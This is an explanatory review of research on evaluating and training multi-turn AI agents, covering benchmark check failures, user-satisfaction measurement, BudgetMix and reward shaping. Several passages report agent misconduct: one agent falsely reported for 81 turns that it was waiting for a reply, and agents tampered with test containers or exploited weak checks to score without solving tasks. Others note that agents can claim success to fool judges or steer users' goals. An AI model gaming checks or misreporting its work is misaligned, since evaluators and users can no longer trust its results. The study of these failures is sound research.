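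Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show how the risk of failure changes during a task, and suggests running each task more than once. In the example, two attempts at the same 100-step task would both succeed 41 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if all tasks were equally risky. Zhao applied this to data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For five leading models in one release of the data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling risk. In another release, the answer depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

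### Valid steps and the wrong result

Making each step more reliable doesn't help an agent that is carrying out the wrong plan. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. The team gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. One question was about the personas of language models, the other about detecting when a model that works on tables is getting unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

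The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering except for one software fault, which the researchers had to fix. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own. But they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues trace the failures to decisions about the project as a whole. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches, tested them on small datasets with artificial changes, and dismissed them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the resulting paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

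Both agents constantly corrected small things by rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither started again with a different approach. An AI reviewer of the drafts never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Each revision made the paper more accurate, but it still didn't answer the question.

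The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. One agent never used the best review tool it had been told to use. A check on a newly added paragraph can easily miss that the whole paper is too long, and a step the agent never takes gets no score.

Some of the steps could be called bad, since an expert watching the work might have immediately rejected an experiment on a few hand-picked examples. But that expert would be judging the experiment by what the finished paper needed, which takes much more than checking that the code ran and the statistics were correct.

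The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. The researchers acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed many of the same problems, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. Stronger models have appeared since.

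Failures of this kind also occur in smaller tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report would have been reasonable if Alex had received the message, but the agent never checked whether he had.

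Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The fault typically entered in the first fifth of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the task failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. None of the attempted corrections removed the fault. These results make recovery look worse than it is, because the sample excludes any run that recovered fully.

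An agent can fail just as badly through an omission that looks harmless at the time, such as not writing down a reading. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations that are too long for the model to keep all its readings in view. In 29 of 32 failures on the longest investigations, GPT-6.1 Sol left notebook space unused. In the other three, it filled the notebook only after the readings it needed had dropped out of view.

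An agent can do the work correctly and still fail the task because of the answer it returns. Wan and colleagues tested agents on chains of 20 subtasks and set aside two groups of chains that no model could reliably pass. In 77 percent of the remaining failures, the agent had put the software in the correct final state but then returned an answer that the grader rejected. Nearly all of these cases came from two of the simulated systems, so this may be a problem with particular tasks more than a general weakness.

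### Better results without better steps

Training on final results should help with all of this, because it rewards the agent only for completing the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that it does raise success rates, but mostly without improving the individual steps.

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO, and compared them with the same models before this training. In FrozenLake, an agent must find a path across a grid. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it, up to ten times. BFCL tests the use of software tools, and InterCode-SQL tests database queries.

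To compare single steps, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations, half from the trained model's trajectories and half from the original's. Each model proposed 16 next actions, and the researchers averaged their scores. In DeepCoder-MT, the score was the share of tests that the submitted program passed. In FrozenLake, they scored each move by its exact value, assuming perfect play within the remaining turns and a discount factor of 0.95. If reaching the goal is worth 1, a move that leaves the agent five moves away is worth 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and one that leaves it seven moves away is worth 0.70.

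| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the trained model chose the better step | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task success when continuing after an error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Task success when continuing after an error, original model | 22.9% | 38.6% |

In ordinary situations, the trained model's steps were on average no better than the original model's, and perhaps slightly worse, but after an error they were clearly better. The trained model's advantage also grew over the course of a trajectory, starting at zero or below.

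The researchers introduced the errors artificially and describe them as stand-ins for real ones. In FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT they had a weaker model damage the program. A further test used 191 faulty tool calls that the models had made themselves in BFCL. The trained model corrected 41.4 percent of them at the next step, compared with 27.2 percent for the original, so the better recovery isn't limited to errors the researchers introduced. This result also fits Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to carry on from their own mistakes.

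During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average score for single steps fell by 0.097. The step scores came from a fixed set of 512 situations that the original model had reached, so part of the fall could come from situations the trained model no longer reaches. The comparison in the table avoids this problem by drawing equally on both models.

A lower score also doesn't always mean a worse step. A rough first program that reveals which tests fail may be a good start, like the airport question in conversation B, but it scores badly on the share of tests passed. The FrozenLake scores don't have this weakness, but they are calculated as if a perfect player took over after each move, and the trained model doesn't play perfectly.

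### Why the whole can improve

Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's actions were under the original model. On a set of terminal tasks, they used the negative logarithm of each action's probability, which is higher for less likely actions. The trained model's actions averaged 12.20 and the original model's own actions averaged 10.25, with a lot of overlap. Most of the trained model's actions were therefore ones the original might also have taken.

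For complete trajectories, they added up the difference in log-probability between the two models:

Σ [log π_trained(response) − log π_original(response)].

This came to about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories and 26 for the original model's. Small differences in each response compound, so a model that is 1.5 times as likely as another to give each of 50 responses is more than 600 million times as likely to give all 50. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly makes the model better at combining plausible actions into a trajectory that works.

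This explanation is reasonable, but the numbers don't prove it. On average, any model gives its own trajectories a higher probability than another model does, so one would expect a positive total. The total also includes the written reasoning before each action, while the measure of surprise covers only the action, so some of the difference may come from how the trained model reasons rather than how it combines its actions. A large gap remained after matching trajectories by length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

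A simpler part of the explanation is that mistakes do little harm when there is time to fix them. Suppose a careful agent writes a correct program on its first attempt 50 percent of the time, but each later attempt has only a 10 percent chance of fixing a faulty one. A persistent agent's first attempt is correct only 40 percent of the time, but each later attempt has a 30 percent chance of fixing a faulty program.

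| Attempts allowed | Careful agent | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 58% |
| 5 | 67% | 86% |

Training that allows five tries and rewards only the final result will favour a persistent agent. Basic GRPO credits every step of a successful run equally, so it also reinforces a poor first draft if a later try succeeds.

### Training with fewer turns

Zhu and colleagues found that the improvement shrinks when the agent has fewer turns, as it should if it comes mostly from recovery. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them.

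| Task | Original model | Trained with all turns | Trained with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 → 61.6 | 28.7 → 72.4 | 37.6 → 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 → 48.3 | 29.2 → 59.0 | 38.1 → 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 → 26.4 | 2.5 → 30.2 | 8.5 → 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1 → 33.5 | 23.1 → 46.0 | 28.9 → 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary training gave no advantage on any of the four tasks, even though the tasks were still possible. An agent can in principle solve every DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL task with a single submission, and the other two also left plenty of room for improvement.

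BudgetMix, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes only the number of turns allowed in training. For each task, the program picks a random limit between 10 and 100 percent of the maximum, in steps of 10 percent. It gives the agent the limit and the number of turns remaining, and the agent gets no reward for success unless it finishes within the limit. A low limit makes the agent more likely to miss the reward after a poor first attempt, while a high limit still leaves it enough turns to practise recovering.

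BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters, averaged over the four tasks, both model sizes and three training algorithms. With all the turns, it did about as well or slightly better. Single-step scores stayed level or rose a little during training instead of falling.

Part of the gain may come from familiarity, because ordinary training never included a tight limit. The better step scores suggest that familiarity does not explain all of it. All of the trained models were small, so it is unclear how much BudgetMix would help the much larger models behind commercial agents.

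Scoring the steps directly is another option, and it worked when the scores were exact. On FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its calculated value kept the agent's advantage when turns were short. So did GiGPO, a method that compares different actions taken from the same situation. But nobody can calculate the exact value of a tool call in BFCL. There, with a quarter of the turns, GiGPO solved 3.4 percent of the tasks and PPO, which learns to estimate the value of each situation, solved 4.2 percent, compared with 3.0 percent for the original model. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge each step didn't produce consistently good scores either, and an agent can exploit even a judge that seems accurate.

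### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can rewrite a faulty program, but it often can't take back a payment or restore a deleted database. Zhu and colleagues warn that training on final results may prepare agents poorly for such actions. In the example above, the persistent agent is the better programmer as long as failed tests do no harm. But the careful agent is better for bank transfers, where only the first attempt counts, so a test that allows retries will rank the two agents in the wrong order for that task.

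Wan and colleagues gave each of 19 models five attempts at every task. Every model solved between 85 and 92 percent of the tasks at least once, but the share solved on all five attempts ranged from 42 to 86 percent. The second figure is more relevant for an agent that spends a customer's money, because it measures consistency.

Resetting an agent doesn't undo what it did. Returning to an earlier point in the chat would not have restored the account that the waiting agent renamed. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

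BudgetMix helps only indirectly, by making retries scarcer. A wrong payment still uses up just one turn, the same as a wrong search. A developer could instead end the training attempt with a reward of zero as soon as the agent makes a mistake that it couldn't reverse in real use. The persistent agent's average reward would then be 0.4 and the careful agent's 0.5, so training would favour care. This requires a simulation that recognises such mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

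A careful agent can carry out the payment step correctly and still buy the wrong flight. An independent check has to compare the booking with the user's original message before payment, because the agent's own summary may have lost the 3 p.m. limit. Wang and colleagues judged that checks of this kind, which look for evidence the agents have overlooked, could have addressed most of the failures they studied, though they did not test this on running agents.

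## Judging whether the whole conversation succeeded

Checking the agent's work before payment, or rewarding it afterwards, requires judging whether the agent did what the user wanted. In the flight example, a program can compare the booking with three limits. Many conversations leave no record that a program can check this way, so the user, an outside reader or a language model has to judge them. All three make mistakes, and training can reinforce behaviour that benefits from those mistakes.

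### Checking the final state

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent changes records in a simulated database. As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends up identical to a reference version and its messages contain the required facts, which a program looks for as exact text. This costs almost nothing to run and politeness can't sway the result. But it misses rudeness, wasted turns and promises that leave no trace in the database.

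The check's accuracy also depends on its reference. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. For each task, they tested the check on the correct solution, harmless variations on it, near-misses with a skipped step or a slightly wrong value, and a run that did nothing. The check sorted all of these correctly on only 89 tasks. On another 33, it caught about half of the near-misses.

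On 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks, because the reference solution left the database unchanged and only the database was graded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) had already criticised the original τ-bench for tasks with empty reference answers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a newer benchmark of business workflows, requires the check for each of its 507 cases to reject runs that do nothing or that have wrong, missing or extra effects.

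State checks can also be too strict. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues had three experts review 496 agent runs, including the tool calls and the changes the agents made. The review took 89 hours, about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 18.5 percent of cases.

| Benchmark | How it judges success | Runs reviewed | Agreement with experts |
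|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (retail) | Final database and required statements | 112 | 90% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the answer for factual claims | 89 | 87% |
| BFCL | Exact tool calls and simulated state | 200 | 80% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges the run | 95 | 69% |

In one τ²-bench task, the user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. In another, the user wanted to return two orders, and the agent only transferred the user to a human. The agent passed because the database hadn't changed and wasn't expected to.

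Agents can also tamper with the programs that grade them. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100 percent on three coding benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the agent could modify the container in which the tests ran. They also found a data-processing check that compared only totals, so it gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

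Writing a good check for every task takes expert time, so Zhang and colleagues had a coding agent write them from the task descriptions. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The generated checks reached 0.79 on τ²-bench. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, only 45 percent of the correct reference solutions passed the generated checks, so an agent trained on them would often get no reward for a correct solution. Their rule of trusting the database when it disagrees with the conversation still seems worth copying, because an agent can easily write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it.

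### Asking the user at the end

The user may know things that the check doesn't cover. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people, who played the customer in 165 tasks and then filled in a survey. The participants judged 70.6 percent of the runs that failed the official check to be successful, and 33 percent of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If "successful" means the same in both figures, people were about equally likely to approve of a run whether it had passed or failed.

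The official check is part of the problem, since it gives the same pass mark to a completed task and a correct refusal. But customers can also overlook a wrong entry in a database. The experts who studied the records closely for Vaghasiya and colleagues' review agreed with 90 percent of the τ²-bench verdicts, although they reviewed a newer version of the test and a different agent.

Surveying real users costs the developer little, but many won't respond. Paid participants will respond, but they are playing a role and lose nothing if the assistant books the wrong flight. An assistant can also raise its rating by ending the conversation well, because people don't weigh every moment of an experience equally.

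### What people remember

In an experiment reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the participants held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still painful but less so. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one, even though it involved more total pain.

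Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) contrast such judgments with what they call temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding a moment of misery should always make the whole experience worse. They had people rate short film clips moment by moment and then as a whole. According to a later account of the study, *From Experience to Memory*, the overall rating was best predicted by the peak-end rule, a weighted average of the most intense moment and the last one.

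Suppose we score a user's satisfaction with each reply from 0 to 10, and the peak and final scores equally determine how they remember the conversation.

| Satisfaction with each reply | Sum | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2, 9 | 15 | 3.75 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 9, 5 | 20 | 4 | 7 |

The steady conversation has the higher sum and average, but the one that ends in triumph has the higher remembered rating. Adding a bland closing message rated 5 raises the sum but lowers the remembered rating. A final rating therefore gives an assistant less reason to pad the conversation than summed approvals do, but more reason to make the ending impressive.

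*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found a similar effect of the ending in chatbot conversations, where a successful suggestion in the last turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did.

The rule has limits. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the effect of peaks and endings weakens between three and seven weeks after an experience. In everyday life, where emotions are milder, people's ratings of a whole day followed how they felt on average and depended little on how the day ended. Most conversations with an assistant are more like an ordinary day than like holding a hand in cold water, so the average experience may matter more than the classic experiments suggest.

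Developers can at least ask the same person to rate both each step and the whole conversation. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that, in the film study, people who rated each moment gave similar overall ratings to people who didn't.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later outcomes can reveal errors that users miss during the conversation, because they don't depend on how the conversation felt. An airline's records show whether the passenger flew on Friday and landed before 3 p.m., and a software team can see whether a repair still works after a month.

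Outcome measures arrive late, however, and luck can distort them, as it can late ratings. The developer also has to link a private conversation to events outside it. An assistant can game these measures too. If reopened cases count as failures, it can improve its score by making cases harder for customers to reopen.

Besides low response rates, asking the user again later has a problem with memory. After several weeks, people rely more on what they generally know about an event than on its details, so a late rating of one conversation may partly reflect what the user thinks of chatbots.

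### Reading the transcript

An outside reader can judge a conversation even when there is no database to check and the user never answers a survey. How well this works depends on what the reader judges. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), outsiders' satisfaction ratings matched users' own ratings better for single turns than for whole sessions. But in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic judges agreed with people more about the agent's outcome than about its process.

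These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Satisfaction with a whole session depends on expectations that may never appear in the transcript, whereas the outcome of a computer task is usually visible. People still misjudge visible outcomes. When an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from an existing human-labelled collection, 8 turned out to be failures. In one, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose a mattress pictured with a mobile screenshot.

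hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* recommends asking only whether the conversation achieved its intended outcome, yes or no. In its example, an assistant asks a user how working with a colleague went. The user has no feedback, and the assistant replies that this is no problem and they can share it later. Each reply is polite, but *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* marks the conversation as a failure because the assistant never asked why and got nothing useful. It also advises checking any model judge against experts before relying on it.

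Model judges are cheaper than expert readers and can work at any scale, but they are often inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge that MCP-Atlas uses for all 500 of its tasks. When they gave it the same input twice, with its randomness setting at zero, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be off by 5 percent, but it failed answers that were off by 4 percent on 100 tasks and passed answers that were off by 6 percent on 40.

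Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, and the agent's scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. Some of that spread comes from the agent, whose behaviour varied between runs. But the benchmark also has a model write new grading criteria for each run, so the same work can be judged by a different standard each time.

A fluent agent can fool a model that judges the transcript by claiming success. Vaghasiya and colleagues therefore propose having programs check the facts first and a model judge only what programs can't, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly. The model can't overturn a failed check. On 70 new tasks attempted by six models, their method agreed with experts in 95.5 percent of cases, and in the other 19 it failed attempts that the experts passed. The researchers designed the tasks to suit the method, so it might be less accurate on conversations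 with no clear final state.

### Simulating the user

A simulated user can produce thousands of conversations and rate them. Since the developer gives it a goal, nobody has to infer from the transcript what the user wanted. But it may not behave or judge like a real person.

Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with people, using the same agent throughout. The agent passed the official check in 63.6 percent of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8 percent of those with simulated users. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained, which made the agent's job easier. The researchers tried to make one simulator more realistic by describing human behaviour in its prompt, but this made it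 less like people overall.

Simulators had a different bias when they acted as judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than people did on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on task completion. An assistant trained on these ratings could therefore learn a manner that real customers find robotic. Methods that use simulated users to look ahead, such as Wu and colleagues', are subject to such errors.

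Seshadri and colleagues found that the choice of user simulator alone could change an agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. They then compared simulated users with people from four countries on 18 retail tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the American participants on tasks it had never completed in five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0 percent on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

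Part of the first gap could be chance, because the researchers picked tasks that had failed five times in a row in simulation, and a few more attempts might have succeeded. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the second gap. The agent also succeeded with 50.6 percent of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator predicted its results less accurately for the latter group, which a developer who tested only on simulated users wouldn't notice.

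Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for broad comparisons. They suggest having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### Rating turns or rating conversations

Researchers were combining task success with the quality of the interaction long before chatbots used language models. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed scoring a spoken dialogue system by

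performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ).

Here κ measures how reliably the system and the user exchanged the right information, and each cᵢ measures a drawback, such as the number of turns spent correcting misunderstandings. N puts these quantities on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction, so a developer who has surveyed some users can use the formula to estimate how satisfied others would be.

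Their worked example uses invented data for two train-timetable systems. System A conveyed the right information more reliably, with an average κ of 0.83 compared with 0.66 for system B. But A needed many more corrections, and corrections had a larger fitted weight (0.78) than success (0.40), so B scored higher overall. Fitting the weights to satisfaction can therefore favour a system that fails more often but annoys people less. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers applied the method to real systems, it could predict ratings but couldn't distinguish between groups of users.

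In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested turn ratings against conversation ratings. People compared or rated chatbots in six-turn conversations. The researchers expected their main model to be the best. The table shows how often each method favoured it when they asked people which chatbot they preferred or would like to talk to for longer.

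| Main model compared with | Choosing between two replies each turn | Choosing between two whole conversations | Rating each reply alone | Rating one conversation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version that could give shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every comparison. Choosing between replies worked very well against the model without dialogue training, probably because a nonsensical reply is obvious mid-conversation. Whole-conversation methods did slightly better when the differences were subtle. The final ratings also depended more on later turns, though people gave them right after the conversation, when the last turns were still fresh. The comparison shows which methods separate the models most clearly, but not which method is right, because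 there was no independent measure of success.

More recently, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* that feedback on each turn improved an assistant slightly more than feedback on whole conversations. They had a model comment on failed and successful conversations, then used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions. They tested this on database requests from Laban and colleagues' experiments, in which each request arrives in pieces. Accuracy averaged 0.333 at the start, 0.388 with comments on whole conversations and 0.408 with comments on each turn. However, the turn comments included a forecast of whether the conversation would succeed, so they were more than approval of single replies.

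The strongest case for judging individual turns is in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a few key turns often determine whether a user is satisfied, and that a score for the whole conversation dilutes their effect. For example, if a user rates 19 replies at 5 and one at 1, the average is still 4.8. A whole-conversation score also can't show which reply caused the trouble.

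The first objection applies more to averages than to verdicts on success, since one wrong booking is enough to turn a 1 into a 0. The second, which is the credit assignment problem again, applies to both. But turn ratings have the opposite weakness, because a user who doesn't yet know about the late landing may give the disastrous reply a 5.

In Wang and colleagues' data, turn ratings were hard to predict. They used 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated during planning tasks in Chinese. Ordinary model judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' ratings. Giving the judge a summary of how the same user had rated earlier conversations raised this to 0.36, which is still weak. Their benchmark replaces one reply in a stored conversation and predicts the new reply's rating. This isolates the reply, but the conversation isn't continued, so the benchmark doesn't measure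 how the reply would affect later turns.

### What counts as the goal

All of these methods need a standard of success, but users often change their minds about what they want. Suppose the user who asked for a Friday flight under $300 learns of a $90 Saturday flight and books it. The conversation failed by the standard of the original request, but few people would call it a failure.

The simplest standard is the *stated goal*. A developer can write the check before the conversation starts, and the assistant can't change the target. But this standard penalises an assistant for telling users about options they hadn't considered, and it helps little with vague requests like "a flight to London on Friday".

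Judging by the *revised goal* means asking whether the user got what they wanted by the end. This fits ordinary conversation better but lets the assistant steer the user towards something easier. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the assistant did this by talking people out of their trips when the booking tool failed. Raters therefore need to record each change of goal, who suggested it and whether the reasons given were true. The transcript may not show whether a reason was true. For example, a claim that Friday's flights are full has to be checked against the airline's records.

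A third possibility is *later endorsement*, which leaves the decision to the user but gives them time to see the results. It is unclear how long to wait, since someone can be pleased after a week and sorry after a year. It is also unclear how much weight memory should have. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure if a gentler ending makes patients judge the whole episode less bad. Those who say no are putting the patient's experience above the patient's later judgment. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* discusses the same dilemma, which a developer would face if a comforting end to a bad conversation reliably improved its rating.

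The remaining standard is the *user's interests*, meaning what is good for the user whether or not they ever approve. It is the only standard that counts a harm the user never regrets as a failure. For example, some people in Sharma and colleagues' data acted on false beliefs and still rated the conversations highly. This standard can be criticized as paternalistic, and raters will often disagree about what is good for a user.

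| What happens | Stated goal | Revised goal | Later endorsement | User's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user switches to Saturday after hearing the true fares | Fail | Pass | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| The user switches because the assistant wrongly said Friday was full | Fail | Pass, unless the rater checks the claim | Depends on whether the user finds out | Probably fail |
| The user gets the right flight but later regrets the trip | Pass | Pass | Fail | Disputed |
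| The user asks for praise of a false theory, gets it and never has doubts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

For everyday tasks, the most sensible default is to judge the conversation by the user's revised goal, provided that the assistant didn't change it by misleading or pressuring the user. Evaluators can check a sample of conversations by asking whether users later endorse them. The user's interests are best used as the standard only in disputes about facts or serious harm.

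Two raters can agree on everything that happened and still give opposite labels because they apply different standards. Developers can reduce this by having raters write down the goal before they judge the result, and by storing separate labels for the request, the final goal and any harm. A single 0 or 1 would hide the disagreement, and the policy would learn from whichever standard the rater used.

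## Turning step scores into a training reward

A verdict on the whole conversation comes only at the end. Scores for single steps come sooner and there are more of them, but the developer needs a rule for turning them into a reward. Three obvious rules are to add the scores, average them or take the lowest. A fourth ignores the scores and rewards changes in progress, measured here by the share of the user's three requirements that the booking meets. The table assumes that the flight in conversation A, which lands too late, costs less than $300.

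| Rule | Conversation A (wrong flight) | Conversation B (right flight) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings | 5.4 | 1.6 | A |
| Mean rating | 0.90 | 0.53 | A |
| Lowest rating | 0.9 | 0.3 | A |
| Total change in progress | 2/3 | 1 | B |

Every rating in A is at least as high as every rating in B, so it's hard to find a rule that puts B first. Using only the highest rating, or only the last, gives a tie at 0.9. Subtracting 2 points per turn puts B ahead, −4.4 to −6.6, but only because B is shorter, and the same rule would give an even higher score to an assistant that gave up after one turn.

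The progress rule gets the order right because somebody compared the booking with the request. No calculation based on the ratings alone could get it right, because the rater didn't know about the 5 p.m. landing.

Counting requirements is still a poor way to score single steps. In B, the airport question and the report on fares meet no requirement, so they score 0 and the booking gets the full 1. This is almost the same as giving a single score at the end.

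### Charging for lost progress

Rewarding progress also fails if the developer doesn't penalize steps back. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is a positive circuit like those in Knox and Stone's experiments, except that here the researchers wrote the reward themselves.

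*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a few positions in a row. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the developer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, moving forward and back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough scores higher than one that reaches the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

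Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general method called potential-based shaping. The potential Φ(s) is a number that measures how far the task has progressed in situation s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the developer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to whatever reward the agent already gets. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

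[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every trajectory by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so their ranking by return stays the same.

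The same reasoning applies from any point partway through a task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in situation s by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

Shaping helps the agent learn faster. If the potential equalled the best return achievable from each situation, the agent would need to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows those values in advance, so developers estimate them. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, and the researchers based the potential on how many it had collected, which is much like counting the requirements a booking meets.

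Since shaping preserves the order of policies, it also preserves any mistake in the original reward. If that reward is the sum of the ratings, A still scores higher than B, 5.4 to 1.6, however good the potential is. Undiscounted shaping has no effect on basic GRPO, which compares whole attempts at one task, because it changes every attempt's score by the same amount and subtracting the group average removes the change. Only methods that give steps their own returns can learn faster from shaping.

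### The potential at the end

The condition that the final potential be zero is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of an episode with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

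Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out. In the flight example, the assistant would lose all its accumulated shaping reward when the conversation ended. This loss is what makes shaping harmless. Any remaining reward has to come from another source, such as a check of the booking.

### Progress as the objective

In *ViStep-RL*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) keep the final potential and make it the objective. They train agents on tasks with a series of images, such as reading the text in each image and later naming the one that contained a certain word. Each image disappears when the agent moves on, so the agent has to save what it will need.

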